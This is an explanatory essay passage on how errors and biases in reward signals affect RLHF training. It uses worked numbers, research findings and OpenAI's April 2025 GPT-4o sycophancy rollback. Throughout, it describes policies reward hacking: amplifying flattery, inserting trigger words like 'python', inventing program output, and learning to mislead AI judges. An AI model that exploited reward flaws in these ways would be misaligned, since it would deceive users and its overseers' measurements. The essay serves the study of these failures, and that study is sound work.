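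### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a developer has 100 pieces of career advice, each with one delayed rating. The true values and the random errors in the ratings are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer picks the advice with the highest rating. On average, that rating is 3.5 points above the mean, but the advice's true value is only 1.8 points above it.

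With normal distributions, the expected true value of an answer with a given score is

mean + (score − mean) × V / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true values and σ² the variance of the errors. Here both are 1, so half of the apparent advantage is error.

| Answers to choose from | Lead of the highest score over the mean | True lead of that answer | Lead of the truly best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
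| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Random error makes selection less effective, but choosing from more answers still helps, as does reducing the error. If four clients rated each piece of advice, the true lead of the top-rated piece out of 100 would rise from 1.8 to 2.2.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if no single estimate is biased. With three equally good options and a standard deviation of 1 in the estimates, the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. This gap shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation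 apart.

They recommend Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the average, as the formula above does. In the career example this halves every lead, so the developer has realistic expectations but still picks the same advice.

The adjustment can change the choice when some answers are harder to judge than others. Suppose the errors in ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 for advice about CVs and 2 for advice about emigrating. True values in both groups have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the groups are equally large, more than 99% of ratings above 4 are for emigration advice. The emigration advice rated above 4 has an average true value of 1.0, while the few pieces of CV advice rated that highly average 3.4. Neither group's ratings are too high on average, yet choosing by raw ratings favours the topic on which raters are less reliable. The formula corrects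 this by multiplying ratings of CV advice by 0.8 and ratings of emigration advice by 0.2.

### Rare but enormous errors

A few very large errors can do much more damage than normally distributed ones. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether the usual penalty on KL divergence protects against these large errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

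Suppose the probability that an answer's reward has an error above x is 1/x³ for x above 1, so one answer in a million has an error above 100. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 1.5 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it instead gives answers with errors above 10,000 in 0.01% of cases, it gains the same amount at a divergence of 0.002. The policy's other answers stay the same, so their average true value does not improve. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 1.5 points from error would take a divergence of at least 1.1.

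Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy, yet are no better than it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty for moving away from the original policy raises the true value without limit, as long as the true value has no upper limit.

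Recorded outcomes can contain much larger errors than ratings on a ten-point scale, because the scale limits how wrong a rating can be. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so one client who made a fortune by luck can outweigh thousands of others. A developer could cap the reward, but Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading system trained with a capped reward would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

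The researchers examined two open reward models, whose rewards looked mostly light-tailed, and searched for texts with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, at a divergence of 13. The search could cover only a tiny part of all possible texts. The researchers also think real errors probably depend on the true value.

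Such dependence can make selection fail even when errors are light-tailed and average zero. In an example from the paper, true values have a standard deviation of 1. Rating errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within 1 point of the average, and all other ratings are exact. If a developer accepts only answers rated above 1, the accepted answers have an average true value of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers this average to 0.34, because most answers that pass are then near-average ones with large positive errors.

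### Fresh noise and frozen noise

Random error does least harm when it is new each time the policy receives a reward. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for REINFORCE, a simple training algorithm. After the policy gives an answer, REINFORCE adjusts the policy to make that answer more likely, in proportion to the reward. If every reward includes a new error with a mean of zero, the errors leave the average adjustment (the expected policy gradient) unchanged. They make individual adjustments more variable, but averaging over K answers divides this extra variance by K.

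A bias changes the average adjustment itself:

expected gradient = correct gradient + gradient of the policy's average bias

A gradient is the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest. If a rating is the answer's true quality plus the rater's bias, the gradient of the rating is the gradient of quality plus the gradient of bias. Averaging over more answers does not remove the second term, which is zero if raters are equally generous to every answer.

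When the noise in each rating is independent, a developer may do better to buy many cheap ratings than a few careful ones. Timor and colleagues derive the rule that the developer should minimise the cost of a rating multiplied by its error variance. Suppose a follow-up interview costing £c has an error variance of 1 + 10/c, where the 1 comes from luck in the client's life that no interview can remove. A budget of £5,000 pays for 500 interviews at £10 or 100 at £50. The average of the cheap interviews has an error variance of 0.004, compared with 0.012 for the expensive ones.

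But delayed ratings arrive too slowly for this, so developers fit a reward model to a limited set of them. Any random error left in the reward model then no longer varies, and the policy's reward is off by the same amount every time it gives the same kind of answer.

Suppose two phrasings of some advice are equally good and equally common, but the clients who rated the first happened to be in better moods, so the reward model scores it 0.3 points higher. Neither phrasing would have a lasting advantage if training used fresh ratings, but with the frozen score and τ = 0.1, the ideal trained policy uses the first phrasing e³, or about 20, times as often as the second.

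Unlike a bias, frozen noise would change if the developer collected ratings from new clients. A second reward model fitted to those ratings might score the second phrasing higher, and averaging the two models would reduce the error. Liu and colleagues describe such averaging as a way to make the policy less sensitive to the errors of any one model. It works less well when all the models are fitted to the same ratings.

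Often nothing in a single reward model shows where its error came from. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The error could come from a chance pattern in the data or from raters who like apologies, and a policy can exploit it in either case.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much true value a limited set of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the gain over the original policy is at most

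s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the standard deviation of the true values, K the KL divergence and M the number of comparisons. The number p is the probability that any given answer is relevant to a question. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further optimisation cannot raise this limit.

If every answer is relevant, 1,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations, and a million limit it to 5.4. If only 1% of answers are relevant, as may happen with personal advice, 1,000 comparisons limit the gain to 2.5 standard deviations, and a divergence above 3.0 brings no further benefit. Choosing the best of 100 answers already exceeds that threshold, with a divergence of 3.6.

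Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew closely in line with √ln M, even when random errors, drawn once and kept fixed throughout training, reversed about a third of the labels. They tested methods that select or reweight existing answers, but have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or full policy training.

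### Early measurements of overoptimisation

The classic evidence that true reward can fall during optimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They also replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. They fitted smaller reward models to its comparisons and then optimised against those. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

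d × (a − b × d)

when they chose the best of n answers, and d × (a − b × ln d) when they used reinforcement learning. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000.

The labels contained no random errors, because they always favoured the answer with the higher gold score. The fall in true reward therefore came from the smaller reward models' imperfect learning. Gao and colleagues noted that normally distributed errors independent of the true value could not have caused this fall, since with such errors the true value would keep rising with the score. They suspected that the reward models had learned rules that work only for ordinary answers. For example, if longer answers in the data are usually better,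 a reward model may still reward extra length when it no longer helps.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), researchers have since found the same rise and fall with other training methods and model sizes. Refitting the reward model to new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before and, with delayed ratings, could take a year. In Gao's experiments, reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so a developer would need a large follow-up study before starting to optimise.

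### How a bias in the reward grows

Gao's experiments left out raters' own biases because the gold model was both the rater and the standard of truth. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how optimisation affects one such bias, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They measure optimisation strength by β, which equals 1/τ, so a larger β means a weaker penalty on moving away from the original policy.

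Let g be 1 if an answer has some feature, such as flattering the user, and 0 if it does not. Their first theorem gives the change in how common the feature is under the ideal trained policy:

new share − old share = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / average of exp(βr)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when flattering answers tend to have higher values of exp(βr). Both quantities on the right refer to the original policy's answers, so a developer can in principle predict the change before training. For a yes-or-no feature, the theorem is equivalent to

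new odds = old odds × (average of exp(βr) with the feature) / (average of exp(βr) without it)

Suppose 30% of the original policy's answers flatter the user and earn 0.5 points more reward than the others. The original odds of a flattering answer are 3 to 7. Training multiplies these odds by e^1, or about 2.7, at β = 2 and by e^3, or about 20, at β = 6. Suppose also that the true value of a flattering answer is −1 and that of an honest answer is 0.

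| Optimisation strength β | Flattering answers | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.27 | −0.54 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.45 | −0.90 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.49 | −0.98 |

The bias in the reward is 0.5 points in every row, but the policy's response to it grows. Someone who watches the average reward will see steady improvement. The shares stay the same if rewards also vary within each group, as long as they vary in the same way in both groups.

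The final share also depends on the starting share. If only 1% of answers flatter at first, the share at β = 6 is 17%. A policy that never flatters would not start under this formula, although in practice training can lead to new behaviour.

The theorem implies that weak optimisation increases flattery if flattering answers earn a higher average reward than the others. In the example, the increase is roughly β × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 1 percentage point at β = 0.1.

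Under strong optimisation the average gap in reward can mislead, because exp(βr) gives far more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose honest answers always earn 0.5 points, while flattering ones earn 0 in 99% of cases and 2 in the remaining 1%. At β = 2 the share of flattering answers falls from 30% to 20%, and the developer might conclude that the reward is safe. At β = 6 the share rises to 97%, and nearly all of these are the rare flattering answers that earn 2 points.

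An error can also slow training even when the best answer still gets the highest reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a poor answer can delay progress if its reward is above the policy's current average but below that of the best answer. If a policy's advice averages 4 points, flattery scores 6 and excellent advice scores 9, the policy may stall while giving mostly flattery before it learns to give excellent advice.

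### From raters' preferences to the reward gap

To trace the gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Their bias statistic is the average of

ln[P / (1 − P)]

over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and the data are unlimited, this statistic equals the average reward gap exactly. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. In the table above, this mild preference leads to a policy that flatters in 90% of its answers.

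The proportion of comparisons that agreeing answers win is not enough to predict the gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons, but the statistic is −0.09 because the few overwhelming losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Weak optimisation would therefore make agreement slightly rarer.

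If the Bradley–Terry model fits only approximately, the gap may be smaller than the statistic. When all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is off by 2 percentage points on average, the two differ by at most 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22, so if the statistic is 0.5, the gap is still at least 0.28.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. They conjecture that the bias from shared false beliefs is worst when the user also rates the answers. Delayed ratings of personal advice nearly always come from the user, since only the user has lived with the consequences. The user may correct the false belief during the delay, but only if the consequences show that it was false.

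### Measurements on existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the assistant's answer, such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that aimed to be accurate, then scored them with three open reward models trained on human comparisons. The answers that supported the user earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar results across the three models.

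They then divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, and used a reward model to choose the best of N answers from a different language model. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and rarer on prompts where correction had. The second language model also became more sycophantic after training with PPO.

The best-of-N result is less surprising than it sounds, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But it does show that a gap measured on answers written for the test can predict what happens when the reward model selects from another model's ordinary answers.

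Part of the gap may come from style. The instructions that produced agreeing answers may also have made them more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. The three reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and commercial ones may behave differently. The experiments started from finished reward models and did not measure the mixed-pair statistic on human raters, so only the theorems link the raters to the reward. The theorems assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, so they leave out frozen noise. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that would, in theory, stop the increase.

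### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare account of a company training a deployed model on a biased signal. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

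A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores flattering answers 0.4 points lower than honest ones, and user ratings score them 0.8 points higher. With a 20% weight on user ratings, flattering answers earn 0.16 points less overall. With a 40% weight, they earn 0.08 points more. If 30% of answers are flattering at first, training at β = 6 reduces that share to 14% with the 20% weight and raises it to 41% with the 40% weight. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account does not give its weights.

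OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, based on thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. Users' preference for answers that agreed with them could therefore have raised both the training reward and the results of the user trial. OpenAI now says it will block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

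The case fits the theory but does not test it, because OpenAI described no experiment that separated the effect of user ratings from the effects of the other changes. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

Ratings collected weeks later might have exposed some of the harm, especially from impulsive actions that users came to regret. They probably would not have exposed harm to users who still believed what the model had told them.

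## Experiments with deliberately faulty rewards

Researchers can isolate the effect of a biased reward, which OpenAI's account could not do, by adding a known error to the reward and keeping everything else the same. Most use arithmetic, mathematics or programming tasks, where an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They train the policy with a faulty checker and track the policy's true success rate with an accurate one.

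### Random errors and Youden's index

Suppose a faulty checker rewards a wrong answer with probability ρ₊ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₋, whatever else the answer contains. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₊. The difference is Youden's index, usually written J (which earlier stood for a judgment):

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this index implies for training with GRPO. In the simplest case, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

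dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. Wrong answers become rarer if J is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. At exactly 0, training has no direction.

Halving J roughly doubles the training needed. The polite clients endorsed 30% of unhelpful advice and rejected 10% of helpful advice, which gives a J of 0.6, so training on their answers would take about 1.7 times as long as training on error-free answers. The rate also falls to zero as p approaches 1, because training cannot reinforce correct answers that the policy never gives.

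The researchers tested this on Python programming problems with a small model that could solve 12.8% of them before training.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives.

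*Rate or Fate?* also predicts that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not the final result. The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. The prediction fails if the developer penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, as is normal in RLHF. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J leaves more wrong answers at that point. Random errors in human ratings can therefore worsen the final result unless the developer reduces the penalty.

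### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for 500 steps, with 256 answers per step, then tested them on new sums. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 21% right and OLMo3-7B got 16%.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
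|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% | Normal learning |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82% | 87% | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84% | 80% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85% | 93% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69% | 54% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 1% | 2% | Collapse |

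In a delay, learning is slower but reaches a similar level. This label is generous for OLMo when the checker rejected half of its correct answers, because OLMo fell well short of that level. In a plateau, the true success rate rises but stops too low, and in a collapse it eventually falls.

The plateaus happened because, when the checker tolerated small mistakes, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50. GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when they all score 1.

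With "python", the policy inserted the word and also began to write programs and invent their output instead of working through the sum. The checker rewarded these answers anyway, and the policy lost its original ability.

Youden's index can't explain this collapse. The "python" checker never rejects a correct answer, so ρ₋ is 0 and J cannot fall below 0. The theory for random errors therefore predicts that training would at worst stall. But that theory assumes all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded, whereas here the policy could raise its chance of a reward by writing code. An exploitable error can also look harmless in advance, since Egashira and colleagues found that a checker could cause total collapse even if it accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

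Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all of them were. Training was slower but still worked. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated words that made the language detector fail. Training pushes a policy to avoid false negatives but to keep triggering false positives. For example, if clients mark down advice that contains jargon, a policy can drop the jargon and still give good advice.

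The main results held across three random seeds and, in a shorter run, on a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Which errors a policy exploits

Egashira and colleagues use a quantity they call conditional advantage to explain why "python" did so much more damage than "Certainly". An answer's true advantage is its true reward minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation. A trigger's conditional advantage is the average true advantage of the answers that contain it.

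Suppose a policy answers a question four times and gets it right twice. The correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If a phrase appears in both correct answers and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage on this question is the average advantage of those three answers, (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Conditional advantage resembles the covariance in Shapira and colleagues' theorem, but it relates a feature, such as this phrase, to true quality rather than to the reward used in training.

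The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
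| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase that correlated with wrong answers caused the policy to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase that correlated with wrong answers tended to disappear as the policy learned to do the sums, so the error did little harm. Phrases that correlated with correct answers spread whether they were common or rare, and they led to plateaus.

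If good advice tends to sound confident, a bias towards confident wording should behave like "to the result". Training would make confident wording more common, and the advice would stop improving too early but would not become useless. Flattery seems more dangerous because it often replaces a correction the user needs.

A developer can measure conditional advantage before training only by judging a sample of answers correctly. Egashira and colleagues sampled 9,216 answers and checked them all automatically, which nobody can do for career advice. The results also depend on the policy. A model that had been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that error did it no harm. But tolerance for small mistakes made this model collapse at nearly every setting, whereas it had only caused plateaus in the other models.

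### A narrower tolerance and a less reliable trigger

In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of small errors the checker accepted, allowing errors only above the correct answer or only below it. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the policies trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that it pushed the policies to overestimate or underestimate.

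Suppose the correct answer is 100 and a policy's estimates scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 5. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that aims at 100 earns the reward 95% of the time and can't do better by aiming elsewhere. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 succeeds 48% of the time and aiming at 105 succeeds 68% of the time. Similarly, if clients forgave slightly pessimistic forecasts but not slightly optimistic ones, a policy trained on their judgments would learn to make pessimistic forecasts.

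Triggers that work only some of the time are less harmful. When the checker accepted answers containing "python" 80% of the time, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word, probably because correct answers were always rewarded. Once the policy could solve more than half of the sums, solving them earned more reward than using the word. A bias that only some raters have may therefore be much less dangerous than one that they all share.

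### Occasional use of a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues also alternated the faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step mostly turned the plateaus into delays. With "python", the policy still collapsed at that rate, though a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse required using the perfect checker on every second step.

In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty checker then gave every answer the same score, so all the useful learning came from the perfect checker.

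Perfect checks at only one step in ten still required about 12,800 checks, spread over 50 points in training. If each round of checks were a follow-up survey after a year, the schedule would take 50 years.

### Random errors in larger studies

The 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed differ on how much random error training can tolerate. In one, by Ang Lv and colleagues, the model Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics problems with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. It reached 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. Youden's index is 0.2 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama, so the theory predicts that Llama had the easier task.

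The harm from errors also depends on how they are grouped. In a study by Plesner and colleagues, reversing every reward on up to 15% of questions lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that when every answer to a question is correct, reversing all the rewards leaves them equal, but reversing one makes a correct answer look worse than the others. An error that affects all the compared answers equally can therefore do less harm than independent errors, even though averaging more ratings would not remove it.

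In other experiments, random errors lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. These experiments had a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts a lower final result with such a penalty.

Some of the apparent tolerance to noise may come from the tests. Purely random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but other model families gained little from them. Researchers disagree about the cause. One possible explanation is that the model had seen the test during its original training. It could complete 55% of the problems from the first part of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 4%. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. I therefore trust the direction of these results more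 than their estimates of how much noise training can tolerate.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Some systematic errors give the policy no general trick to learn. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies one such case, an answer key containing mistakes that the model itself tends to make. Earlier researchers had built such a key and reported that training still worked well. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the key's supposedly wrong answers were correct, and removed them.

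When the wrong answers in the key were really wrong, the damage grew steadily with their share. Average accuracy on mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower than with a correct key when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The policy received average rewards 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. It also explored fewer alternatives. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

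A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well. Yet the policy did not collapse, probably because each wrong answer earned a reward only on its own question. Correcting for the error rates did not help, even using the true rates, because the errors depended on the question.

Human raters could cause this kind of damage if they hold misconceptions that also appear in the text language models learn from. For example, if a model has learned a popular myth about pensions and the raters believe it too, training will reward the model for repeating it.

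Zhu and Kang's most direct evidence on human error comes from a dataset of questions that people had translated into database queries. They checked 600 examples, found mistakes in 372 and corrected them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. These were natural human errors, and the models were large, with 32 to 685 billion parameters. However, people had written the reference answers in advance instead of judging the models' answers, and the experiment did not separate random from systematic errors.

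### Leaky tests that did little harm

Systematic false positives do not always spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a widely used set of programming tasks with about three tests each, too few to catch every faulty program. Zhang trained one group of policies on these tests and another on about 100 different tests per task. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and repeated the experiment with three small models.

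In the main experiment, the weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.4 points. But the policies trained on them had a solve rate on new tasks only 0.2 points lower than the others, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. About half of the programs that only the weak tests accepted were wrong. The rest mostly failed the larger test set because of flaws in its tests or conventions.

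The policies did not learn to produce wrong programs more often as training went on. On the task where wrong programs most often passed, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong differed from one another, and untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. The errors seem to have shared no feature that the policy could repeat across tasks. When a wrong program and a correct one both passed, they earned the same reward, so training did not favour the wrong one.

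The study covers only small models and 400 training steps, although extending training to 800 steps produced no growth either. Before training, Zhang ran 16 programs per task through both sets of tests, and the results predicted well where the wrong rewards would later appear. A developer could run a similar check on delayed ratings by closely following a few clients on each topic to see which topics produce undeserved praise.

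### Biased AI judges

Open-ended answers have no perfect checker, so researchers use AI judges as a stand-in for people. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI judge a known bias:

score = judge's original score + α × (1 if the answer has the favoured feature, otherwise 0)

The experiments used an α of 0.5 and tested four features (particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format) on each of two kinds of task. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight cases.

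To explain the timing, they looked at the first 60 steps and divided the odds of the feature among successful answers by its odds among unsuccessful ones. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common among unsuccessful answers.

| Task and feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Later test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions: particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
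| Following instructions: fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions: self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health advice: warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health advice: particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health advice: self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Training without a planted bias raised the model's score for following instructions from 31.7 to 33.3 and its score for health advice from 42.8 to 47.4.

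Policies learned to exploit a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded was correlated with good answers, and changing the size of the bias did not change this order. Self-praise was exploited last but did the most damage on both tasks, so a short trial could miss the most harmful bias. The extent of the damage fits the arithmetic experiments, in which rewarding a feature of bad answers was worse than rewarding a feature of good ones. In the two cases where no exploitation appeared, the researchers suspect that the policy only needed more time.

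The judge has biases of its own, so its original score is not ground truth. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in either of two judges cannot create or hide a growing gap between their scores. A bias towards particular answers could create or hide such a gap.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger "gold" judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They then trained policies on the small judges' scores. They did not plant a bias in either step. Most policies eventually received nearly the maximum score from the judge they were trained on.

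When the small judge scored answers without reasoning first, the gold judge's scores rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With larger judges, the scores still fell, but later. When the small judge had learned to reason like the gold judge, the gold judge's scores kept rising. But when the researchers read the answers of one such policy, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to mislead both judges. That policy also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by a third model, GPT-4.1.

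Testing the small judges on ordinary answers did not predict these outcomes. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, one judge that reasoned scored 89.3 and one that did not scored 89.7, yet the policies trained on them behaved very differently. The third judge's mistake also shows that several AI judges can amount to only a few independent ones, so a developer who uses a second AI judge to check the first may measure the same error twice.

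Gupta and Joshi describe a further problem, incomplete criteria, that a better judge cannot solve. In one study, a strong judge applied a list of criteria reliably throughout training, but the list left out things that mattered, and judges without it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of questions. A survey that asks clients only whether they followed the advice and felt supported could fail in the same way, however carefully they answer.

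*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) is an attempt to predict, before training, which of a judge's known flaws a policy will exploit.

### From checkers to people

None of these experiments trained a policy on people's delayed ratings, which differ from a checker's verdicts in several ways.

People usually give graded scores or compare answers, so a small bias in their judgments should leave more room for learning than the arithmetic experiments suggest. A checker that accepts every answer containing "Certainly" removes all reward for being right. If clients instead add half a point for confident wording on a ten-point scale, a policy still gains three points by improving its advice from 5 to 8. But graded scores are not enough to stop a policy from exploiting a bias. The judges in the last two experiments used them, and in four of Wang and colleagues' six exploited cases the policy ended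 up worse than before training.

Delayed feedback also prevents a policy from trying thousands of variations on real clients, but the policy can still try them on a reward model fitted to the clients' ratings. If a trick never appeared in the rated answers, the reward model will not have learned how clients respond to it, though it may overrate the trick by accident. If clients rewarded the trick, the reward model can learn their bias, and the policy can exploit that bias during training long before anyone collects new ratings.

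Human judgment also changes as the answers change. People may grow suspicious of a phrase they keep seeing, while an automated checker will keep accepting it. That suspicion is less likely when each client rates only one piece of advice, because no client can see that thousands of others received the same reassuring sentence. People's judgment can also get worse, as it did when they adopted the bias of Glickman and Sharot's network.

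Answers from stronger models may also be harder to judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an AI judge without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. If people have the same difficulty, a developer who measures their error rate before training will underestimate how often they misjudge the trained model's answers.

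## Detecting and correcting bias that judges share

If every rater makes the same error, a developer who collects delayed ratings cannot identify it from the ratings alone. Researchers who deliberately add an error to a reward do not have this problem, because they know exactly what the error is.

The average of many ratings tends to T(x) + b(x), the true value plus the shared bias. For any function c(x), the true value could be T(x) + c(x) and the bias b(x) − c(x), because the sum is the same. In the first section's example, clients gave an average of 7.0 to a plainly worded recommendation and 7.3 to a confidently worded one. The confident one may be worth 6.8 and gain 0.5 from bias, or it may be worth 7.3 with no bias. We would expect the same ratings in either case, so collecting more of them cannot show which is correct.

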